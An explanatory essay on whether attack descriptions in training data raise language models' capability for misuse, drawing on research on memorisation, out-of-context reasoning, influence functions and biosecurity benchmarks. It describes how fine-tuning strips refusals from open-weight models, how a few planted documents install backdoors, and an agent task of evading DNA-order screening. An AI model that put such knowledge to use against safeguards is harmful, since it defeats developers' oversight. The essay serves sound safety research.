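# Do attack descriptions in training data make AI models more useful for misuse?

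## What would it mean for a description to raise a model's capability for misuse?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it by collecting an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, and adjusting the program until its predictions fit that writing well. Web text includes thrillers, news reports of poisonings, court records, write-ups of computer break-ins and histories of weapons programmes. A factual, technical or fictional text is an *attack description* if a reader could learn from it how someone carried out, or could carry out, an attack.

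According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new AI models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A narrower question is how much of that possible help comes from attack descriptions in the training data. One experiment could not settle that question, because it combines several others whose answers can differ widely.

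### How a model is made, and what a refusal hides

Developers first assemble the *training corpus*, the text the model learns from, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. *Data filtering* means removing chosen documents or words before the model is trained on them.

*Pretraining* comes next. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If a model retains something about chemistry, or about a particular bank robbery, it does so because retaining it improved the predictions, not because someone wrote it into the weights by hand. Saying that a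 model "knows" a fact means that it reliably produces the fact when asked the right question in the right way.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text, and by rewarding good answers. They also teach it to refuse at this stage, by training it on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals or by rewarding it for declining such requests.

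As far as anyone can tell, that mostly doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied tiny models whose abilities they had set up themselves, such as counting how often one symbol occurs in a string. When they fine-tuned a model to count a different symbol, the old ability remained under a thin extra layer of processing, which they call a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or training the model a little further brought the old behaviour back. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, similarly concluded that when they trained GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, to produce less toxic text, what it had learned in pretraining was "not removed, but rather bypassed".

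Both studies used small models and neither concerned weapons, but practical experience with larger models supports the same conclusion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review methods meant to make safeguards resist tampering, and report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo them.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point out that models decline some requests because they lack the knowledge and others because the request breaks a safety rule, and that the two replies look much alike. A tester who reads "I can't help with that" learns little about the reason. *Misuse capability* therefore has to mean how much useful help a model can give towards a harmful act when it does not refuse. Measuring it takes *elicitation*,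 the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, because a low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### From a text to an act

An attack description makes a model more useful to an attacker only if the description changes what the model knows, that knowledge changes the help the model can give, and that help changes what a person achieves. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

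The direct way to study the step from text to knowledge is to train models on different corpora and compare their answers to test questions. Because researchers don't want to publish questions about making weapons, they usually use a *proxy benchmark*, which tests safer, related knowledge instead. The difference between two models can easily be zero, because a document may have no effect among hundreds of millions of others, or may repeat what the model has already learned from them.

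A model may know facts without being able to help someone use them. For example, a model that picks the right answer in a multiple-choice test may be unable to adapt a plan to someone's circumstances or spot why an attempt failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the biology benchmark they use measures factual knowledge, and that real misuse might also require abilities such as operating other software. A model can also help with things it never learned if it reads well enough to use *in-context information*, which is text that a user or a search tool gives it at the time of use.

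*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If a description reached the corpus from the open web, the attacker could probably have read it there too, so a model that merely recites it adds little. Any uplift would have to come from finding the right text, explaining it, combining it with other material or fitting it to the case at hand. O'Brien and colleagues make the related point that an attacker could use the same search tool as a model without using the model.

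Some obstacles to misuse involve no missing information, or involve knowledge that no one has written down. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing, such as sensing that a cell culture is about to fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), holds that risk depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to tools and materials, and the safeguards in place, as well as on the model. In the trials it surveys, models helped people more with work at a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. A study that shows a corpus changing a benchmark score therefore leaves open whether the corpus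 would make an attacker more dangerous.

### Compared with what?

People misunderstand each other even about the first step, from text to knowledge. Saying that a description raised a model's capability means comparing the model with another trained on a corpus that lacked something. That something could be any of at least three things, and much of the confusion comes from switching between them.

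The narrowest comparison takes away a single document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, give it an exact form. For a document *x*,

memorization of *x* = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*)

where accuracy is the share of the document's words, or pieces of words, that the model predicts correctly. To estimate this they trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of the documents, and then compared the models that happened to have seen a given document with those that had not. Text that exists in many near-copies scores low, because removing one copy leaves the rest. The measure tracks how well a model predicts the document itself, which is not the same as how well it could use the contents, but the logic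 of with-and-without carries over.

A wider comparison removes every attack description but keeps the textbooks, journals and manuals. The widest also removes the surrounding field of science or engineering. That field is largely *dual-use knowledge*, which serves both legitimate work and harm, so removing it also makes the model less useful to honest users.

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how much results can differ. Suppose a burglar's memoir describes how he opened a Harlow safe, a make that does not exist. Newspapers retold the story, and the training corpus also contains hundreds of other accounts of safe-breaking, real and fictional, as well as ordinary writing on locksmithing, mechanics and metalwork. Researchers train four models that differ only in their corpus and ask each the same 100 questions about getting into a Harlow safe.

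| Corpus | Correct answers out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60 |
| Everything except the memoir | 60 |
| Everything except all accounts of safe-breaking | 54 |
| No accounts of safe-breaking, and no locksmithing, mechanics or metalwork | 9 |

Whether the dangerous text raised the model's capability depends on which text is removed for comparison. For the same model, removing the memoir changed nothing, removing all the attack descriptions changed a little, and removing the rest of the text about the field as well changed a great deal. One newspaper could therefore report that descriptions of crimes in training data are harmless, and another that cleaning the data is very effective, without either misreading its numbers.

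The relative size of the effects can also reverse. Suppose only the memoir gives a service code that the maker of the safe chose at random. Deleting the memoir takes the model from right to wrong on the one question that asks for the code, and no number of texts on mechanics will restore the answer. So a document's effect depends on whether other texts repeat its contents and whether a model could derive them from something else, and readers can't judge either from how alarming the document looks.

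Real experiments need the same scrutiny. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, filtered out text on dual-use biology in general, so their result is closer to the comparison that deletes a field than to the one that deletes only attack descriptions.

### Being able and being likely

*Propensity* is how likely a model or a person is to do something, as distinct from being able to do it. One model may have detailed knowledge of poisons and almost never discuss them, while another may comply with every harmful request but get the chemistry wrong. Training text could in principle change either propensity or capability, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it affects them differently. Scientific knowledge requires precise facts and comes from a small subset of documents, so it would be easier to keep out than toxic language or a readiness to comply, which don't require such facts. This is their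 guess at why other groups got mixed results from filtering out toxic text.

The distinction applies to people as well. An *imitation effect* is a rise in similar acts, or a change in how people carry them out, after one such act is publicized. A news story about an attack may make one reader want to commit a similar attack and teach another how to do it, and a count of later attacks does not by itself distinguish these effects.

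### Why open weights sharpen the question

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests, watch for abuse, cut off an account and repair a flaw for every user at once. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even so, these defences make it harder for an attacker to use what the model has learned.

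An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest skill can fine-tune away its refusals on a private machine. Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring, revocation and output screening all become unenforceable once the weights are released, because each depends on the developer controlling the deployment. The remaining limits on misuse are what the model knows and its *tamper resistance*, which is how much further training it takes to restore a capability that someone removed or held back. If refusals only bypass knowledge without removing it, tamper resistance will be low, and the contents of the training corpus will matter far more.

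The problem also extends to stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so knowledge that is behind a guarded interface this year may be in a downloadable model next year. Theft of model weights could make this happen sooner, though no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

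### Two starting views

People tend to approach this subject with one of two views. The first is that a model can only repeat what it has read, perhaps in other words, so removing the dangerous text removes the danger. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute came close to this view in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, where he said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". He was speaking of one model and one kind of knowledge, but the reasoning is easy to extend to others, and it appeals to anyone who thinks of a model as a very large library.

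On the opposing view, a capable model can work out facts it has not read. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a harmless case in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements that each related an unnamed place, "City 50337", to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, for example by giving the distance. No statement identified the place. Afterwards the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without having the statements in its prompt or writing out its reasoning. The city's identity represents a dangerous fact that a developer has removed from the training data, and the distances represent hints that remain there.

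The result is striking but limited. The model had about 5,000 clues per city and already knew each city from pretraining, whereas a real method of attack may have many steps and few clues. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complex structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in their comparison. Both models are now old, and current ones can reason at length before they answer.

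Neither picture is entirely right, since models can solve problems whose answers nobody had written down, but they can't work out a randomly chosen service code by reasoning. People disagree about how much of a harmful method follows from general principles and how much consists of particulars that a model must find in some text. Deleting every attack description while keeping the textbooks should remove most of the misuse capability if models mostly repeat what they have read, but little of it if they mostly work things out. The invented scores for the Harlow safe, where that deletion removed six points out of sixty, were based on the assumption that models mostly work things out. Someone who held the library picture would have put a far lower number in that row.

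## How does a language model learn a method from text?

Each small change to a model's weights in training starts from a number called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model has predicted a text. For a text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) x₁, x₂, …, x_T, it is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Σₜ sums over every position t from 1 to T. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. The minus sign turns this into a penalty that is zero when the model gave the correct token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls.

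The training procedure then updates the weights:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient, ∇L, contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient from the weights moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move, and developers keep it small because the model uses the same weights to predict every other text in the corpus.

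Suppose a page contains the invented sentence "The Harlow company cast its first safe in Leeds", and the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.1 percent, for a penalty of 6.9. After the update, the probability might be 0.15 percent and the penalty 6.5. This is the intended change, but if asked where Harlow cast its first safe, the model will almost certainly still name another town.

The training loss has no separate term for methods. A model can memorize a method as a series of specific details, as it would memorize a name such as "Leeds", but long methods are then harder to reproduce because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of ten steps right, it produces all ten correctly about 35 percent of the time. But some steps follow from a general procedure, which a model can learn instead. For example, a corpus contains too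 many worked multiplications for a model to store each result, and weights that carry out multiplication lower the loss on all of them, as well as on problems that don't appear in the corpus.

### Why one reading fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn individual facts. They took half-trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate states, and resumed training with a few invented passages added, such as a political history of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. After every update, they measured the probability the model gave to the right words in 1,800 test sentences. Some of these repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several sentences.

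The probability jumped each time the model met a passage and then sank as training went on with other text. Exact repetition gained most, paraphrase less and combination least. The fading had a regular shape. If R(t) is the share of the gain that survives t updates after the last reading, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

where a is a constant that they measured. The model therefore loses as large a share of the gain between the 10th and the 100th update as between the 100th and the 1,000th.

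When a model sees a fact again before losing what it gained from the last reading, the gains accumulate. If the gap is too long, the model starts from nothing each time, however long the training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the "learnability threshold" and warn that its true value probably varies between kinds of fact. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each reading than a 1-billion-parameter one, but that a model late in its training gained no more than the same model early on. They conclude that more training data helps because a larger corpus repeats more facts often enough for the model to retain them, not because the model learns faster from each reading.

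### Repetition and rewording

The effect of repetition also shows up in finished models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were 10,000. The count is rough, because only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

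People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had already done badly on those. This is good evidence that training on the documents causes the model to know the answers. It also explains how deleting a rare document can have no effect even when no other text repeats its contents, because the model may never have learned them.

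Switching to another general web corpus would probably make little difference. Facts that were common in one of the five collections examined were nearly always common in the others.

Repeating a text in the same words helps a model less than it first appears to. Chang and colleagues showed OLMo either ten identical copies of a passage or ten paraphrases. The probabilities rose faster with identical copies but also fell faster, and about 1,000 updates after the last reading they were roughly the same for both groups. Varied wording matters much more when someone wants to use the knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent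 of questions about the other half correctly. With five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6 percent correctly.

This happened because the models encoded the knowledge at different points in the text. In the single-biography models, Allen-Zhu and Li could read a person's employer from the internal state only just before the employer's name was due, after the model had processed the preceding sentences. In the models trained on varied biographies, they could already read it at the person's name.

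A model trained on a single attack description may be able to continue the text but unable to answer questions about it. This reduces the risk of misuse less than it seems to, because other training data can help the model use what it read. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some people, the model's answers about the others improved too. A model trained on many varied accounts of one kind of event may therefore learn more from a single account of another. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6 percent even with one biography per person.

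Language models can store a great deal of knowledge, so capacity is not the main obstacle to learning a method. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates this capacity in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at the higher rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But these models were trained only on useful facts. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, storage fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Nearly all of a web corpus is junk with respect to any one method of attack, so the results with junk text are probably closer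 to the usual case.

All of this work predates 2025 and used models that are weak by current standards, so its percentages may not hold for the models of 2026. The general picture has held up, with some revisions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is higher than the earlier figure of 2 but of the same order. The frequency account needed more revision. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model at regular points in its training and concluded that how often a fact occurs does not by itself determine whether the model learns or forgets it. The point at which the fact first appears may also matter, as may the different names that texts use for the same thing. The model learned most in the last stretch of training, even though the learning rate was lowest then, possibly because it had little time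 left to forget.

### Five, five hundred and fifty thousand documents

This example shows how steeply learning can rise with repetition. The numbers are invented, but the forgetting curve has the shape that Chang and colleagues measured. Suppose a training run has 500,000 updates, and a way of opening the Harlow safe appears in 5, 500 or 50,000 documents spread evenly through it. Suppose also that the share of a reading's gain that remains t updates after the reading is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ t, which reaches zero at 100,000 updates, and that the remaining gains from different readings add up.

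| Documents | Updates between readings | Share of the last gain left at the next reading | Total gain standing, in single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 40% | about 8 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 80% | about 870 |

With five documents, the model forgets what it learned from each one before it reaches the next, unless one happens to fall just before training ends. With 500, it retains about eight readings' worth at any moment, which might be enough to learn the main outline of the method. The figure for 50,000 documents overstates the benefit, because the gradient shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty. In the storage experiments, ten times as many exposures only doubled what the model stored. The model learns the method long before the 50,000th document, so deleting half of the documents would make little difference.

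Kandpal and colleagues' curve for real trivia rises more gradually than the figures in this table. BLOOM answered a quarter of the questions correctly with only ten relevant documents, perhaps because related text makes some answers easy to guess. But a method usually has several parts. If four of its details are arbitrary and a model recalls each independently at BLOOM's rates, it gets all four right about 0.4 percent of the time at 10 documents and about 9 percent at 10,000. Real details are not independent, since a page that gives one often gives the others. A good model can also work out some details, so the calculation applies only to those it can't.

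### A few planted documents

One finding seems to contradict all this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in training corpora to install a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Roughly the same small number of documents was enough at every size, even though the largest corpus was more than 40 times the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the corpus.

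This weakens the idea that a large enough corpus will always dilute the effect of a few documents. It is also hard to reconcile with the learnability threshold, because spreading the same number of documents through a longer training run leaves longer gaps between exposures. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which may make up part of the difference. A model may also forget a trigger more slowly than an ordinary fact if nothing else in the corpus resembles the trigger, because later updates are then less likely to change what the model learned about it.

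The experiment by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that a few documents can teach a complex skill. A backdoor is one association between a fixed cue and a fixed kind of response, and the attacker writes every planted document to reinforce it. The experiment measured whether the behaviour appears on cue, not whether the model can correctly help someone who describes a difficult task in their own words, leaves things out, runs into trouble and asks what went wrong. In the Harlow example, the closest thing to a backdoor is the arbitrary service code, one string that belongs with one name. A handful of documents might conceivably be enough to teach the model the code, but they would not teach it locksmithing.

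### Which documents an answer depends on

If a skill doesn't come from a few documents, it should be possible to find out where it does come from. The exact method would be to delete a document, retrain the model and compare, as Zhang and colleagues did for small models, but nobody can afford that for millions of documents and a large model. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It asks how the trained weights would shift if one document counted for slightly more in training, and what the shift would do to a given answer:

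influence of x on f = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

In this formula, x is the document and f is a measure of the answer, such as the logarithm of its probability. ∇L(x; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and the document pushes the weights in the opposite direction. ∇f(θ) is the direction of weight change that would make the answer more likely, and the raised T is part of the multiplication that compares these two directions. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss over the whole corpus curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the push on weights that other documents strongly constrain. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

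In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as two-step arithmetic or the slope of a line between two points. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

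For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the shares were 30 percent and zero. Missing text doesn't explain the gap, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step, but those documents ranked low in influence.

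The documents that ranked high for the mathematical questions showed how to do that kind of problem, often with different numbers. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the procedure as a formula or as computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was not true of most factual questions. Individual documents usually mattered less for mathematical questions than for factual ones.

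This suggests that a model would learn the arbitrary details of an attack method from the documents that state them, and the general procedure from many manuals, forum answers and textbooks that do not describe attacks. If so, deleting attack descriptions from the training data would keep the model from learning those details, but it would still learn most of the procedure.

That goes well beyond what Ruis and colleagues tested. They covered three kinds of school mathematics, and the documents that helped showed the same kind of problem being solved. They didn't show that a model can assemble an unfamiliar procedure from distantly related ones, which is what an attacker would need if the direct accounts were gone. Their scores are also approximations that leave out part of the model and all of its fine-tuning. And the 5 million documents are a small sample of the corpus, so it could have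 missed rare texts that matter most for reasoning. The researchers consider that unlikely because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and the pattern disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They call their result evidence rather than proof, which seems right.

### Facts that no document states

A model may also learn a specific fact that no document states, if enough documents hint at it. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, describes an early sign of this from 2023, when Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German, and the models then behaved as described without having seen a single German reply. (The same mechanism is behind worries about models trained on stories about AI.) The text in that experiment still stated the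 fact. In the "City 50337" experiment, the text didn't name the city, and the model had to identify it from its distances to other cities.

Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random numbers. They added noise to the distances given as clues so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. Then they fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different code numbers and a different order of clues, and asked each copy which city a code number stood for. On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they assigned 57 percent probability to the correct one.

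The researchers also put up to 200 of the clues into the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. It did hardly better than chance. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were recalling individual distances and solving the puzzle when they were asked the question. More likely, the training updates had already combined the clues, because weights that treat City 50337 as Paris predict all the distances well.

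A failure rate of 44 percent on a famous city, with thousands of clues in the same format, is hardly alarming in itself. Performance was also uneven on harder puzzles. When the models had to infer a pair of unnamed arithmetic rules, they beat chance but did poorly. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that the models of 2024 were unlikely to succeed in situations that matter for safety, which would require far more complicated inferences. Later work has shown a wider range of inferences, however. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to make sense of examples they meet later. No published test in this line of work has used a real attack method with its key facts removed, so how well models could infer those facts remains a matter of judgement.

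The hints can also appear in documents about other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted French phrases. Deleting every document written in French would have left those phrases in the corpus. Rathi and Radford therefore remove individual tokens rather than whole documents.

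## How is a model's capability for misuse tested?

The most direct way to test a model's capability for misuse is to ask it how to carry out an attack and check the answer. Publishing such questions and answers would itself create an attack description, so researchers use proxy benchmarks or run the sensitive tests in private. The tests range from multiple-choice questions with four options to tasks in which the model works for hours with scientific software. More realistic tests usually cost more and cover fewer cases.

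### Multiple-choice proxies

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants set out how an attacker might use a model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set cost over $200,000 to produce.

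The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge. For the Harlow safe, a question might cover how similar locks work. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

A proxy is useful only if scores on it rise and fall with the knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, and their scores on both sets fell after the researchers trained them to lose the knowledge that the public questions test. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from only two models, both weak by current standards. The private questions also had the same format and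 came from the same project as the public ones, so any trick that works on one set may work on the other.

Scoring needs no human marker. The tester gives the model a question and its options, followed by the cue "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token:

chosen answer = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(ℓ | question and options)

The model never writes a reply, so an ordinary refusal can't affect the score. Li and colleagues compared models with chance and with GPT-4, not with human experts. In 2024 the open model Yi-34B already scored 76.3 percent on the biology questions, which left limited room for later models to improve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for the chemistry questions. The company tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others, and their scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent.

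According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

### Passing without knowing the subject

O'Brien and colleagues used a 1,273-question version of the biology part, WMDP-Bio, and found that a test-taker who knows no biology can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. This is probably because question writers add qualifications to make the correct answer indisputable, but don't add them to the wrong answers.

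To test how often a model could answer correctly from such clues alone, they gave three models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7 percent, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about 180 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so the models were probably using the same clues. Some of those clues may involve real knowledge. If three of the options are false statements about a virus, a model that knows virology can reject them without seeing the question.

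O'Brien and colleagues repaired the test in two ways. The simpler was to delete the 405 guessable questions, leaving 868. On these, the three models averaged about 30 percent without seeing the question, which is close to chance. A different model might do somewhat better, because the researchers used these three to decide what to delete. A model the researchers had trained on unfiltered text scored 52.8 percent on the full test but 43.2 percent on the 868 questions.

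The other repair never shows the options together. The tester puts each answer after the question separately and measures how probable the model finds it:

score(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Each token lowers the total, so the total is divided by the number of tokens, n, to keep long answers from losing just because of their length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because the researchers left out 197 that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

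The second version is harder partly because it removes clues and partly because a model that knows the fact can still get the question wrong. The model may assign a low probability to the test writer's phrasing and a higher one to a wrong answer in more familiar words. Deleting guessable questions can instead overstate a model's knowledge, since the model can still compare the answer options in the remaining questions. A difference between two models is therefore more convincing if it appears in both versions.

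### Open questions

A test without answer options removes most of these clues, but someone has to judge whether each written answer is correct. World-Class Biology, a test from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 96 text questions about research scenarios. For each question, experts wrote a reference explanation and a marking scheme listing what the answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it.

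Reflection AI reports that Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 models, at 47.9 percent, and that Beam scored 37.9 percent. According to SecureBio, the PhD-level biologists who took the test averaged less than 14 percent.

Language models marked the answers using schemes written by experts. Reflection AI gave each answer to Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B and used the majority decision. All three were also among the 13 models tested. Models may give higher marks to answers that resemble their own, so having people mark a sample would be a useful check.

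Experts can also question a model directly. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with backgrounds in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics held technical conversations with an OpenAI model before its launch. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although the work still needed human input. An expert can ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague, which isn't possible in a test with a fixed marking scheme. But the result is a professional opinion, and another team might reach a different one.

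### Troubleshooting laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, also from SecureBio, focuses on working out why laboratory experiments failed, a task that takes up much of laboratory workers' time. The original version has 322 questions, many with images, about textbook knowledge, tacit knowledge and what an experimenter can tell by looking. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on such tests, the questions cover knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. The test includes methods that could be used to cause harm but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

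In the format that Reflection AI used, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and none of the others:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected, and the bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024, so random guessing scores far below the 25 percent it averages on WMDP.

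Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 version. Human experts scored 21.1 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent, Inkling 1T 55.5 percent, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 percent each. With so few questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the leading models. The gap between the models and the experts is much larger than this margin.

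Closed models have similar scores, though on different sets of questions. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 57.4 percent for that model and scores between 40 and 57 percent for the models in the comparison. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) These figures may include questions with images, so they don't show whether the best open-weight models have caught up.

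SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test uses the same format. Its 100 questions cover laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, with Beam scoring highest. According to SecureBio, the median expert scored slightly below 31 percent.

Models score twice as high as the experts, but the experts' scores need careful interpretation. The format gives no partial credit, so a virologist who misjudges one statement out of eight gets nothing for the question, even if she would have fixed the experiment. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions, so people and models may not have taken quite the same test. The comparison shows that models answer difficult written questions about laboratory work better than specialists do, but not that they would do better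 in the laboratory.

Models compare less well with experts on ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection of biology tests (Laurent et al., 2024). Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with an error inserted, along with the disappointing result, and the test-taker has to say how to fix it. OpenAI removes the multiple-choice options and has models write short answers. In its 2026 tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 percent against an expert baseline of 54 percent. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the gap may have closed. Even so, whether a model is "better than experts" at troubleshooting depends on the test.

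### Long tasks with tools

In the most realistic automated tests, the model works as an *agent*, running programs, reading the results and choosing its next step many times over. In one task from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, an agent plans how to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and rejoin, and software checks whether the plan is sound. In another, an agent tries to design an order that would get past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous requests, and three language models grade the result.

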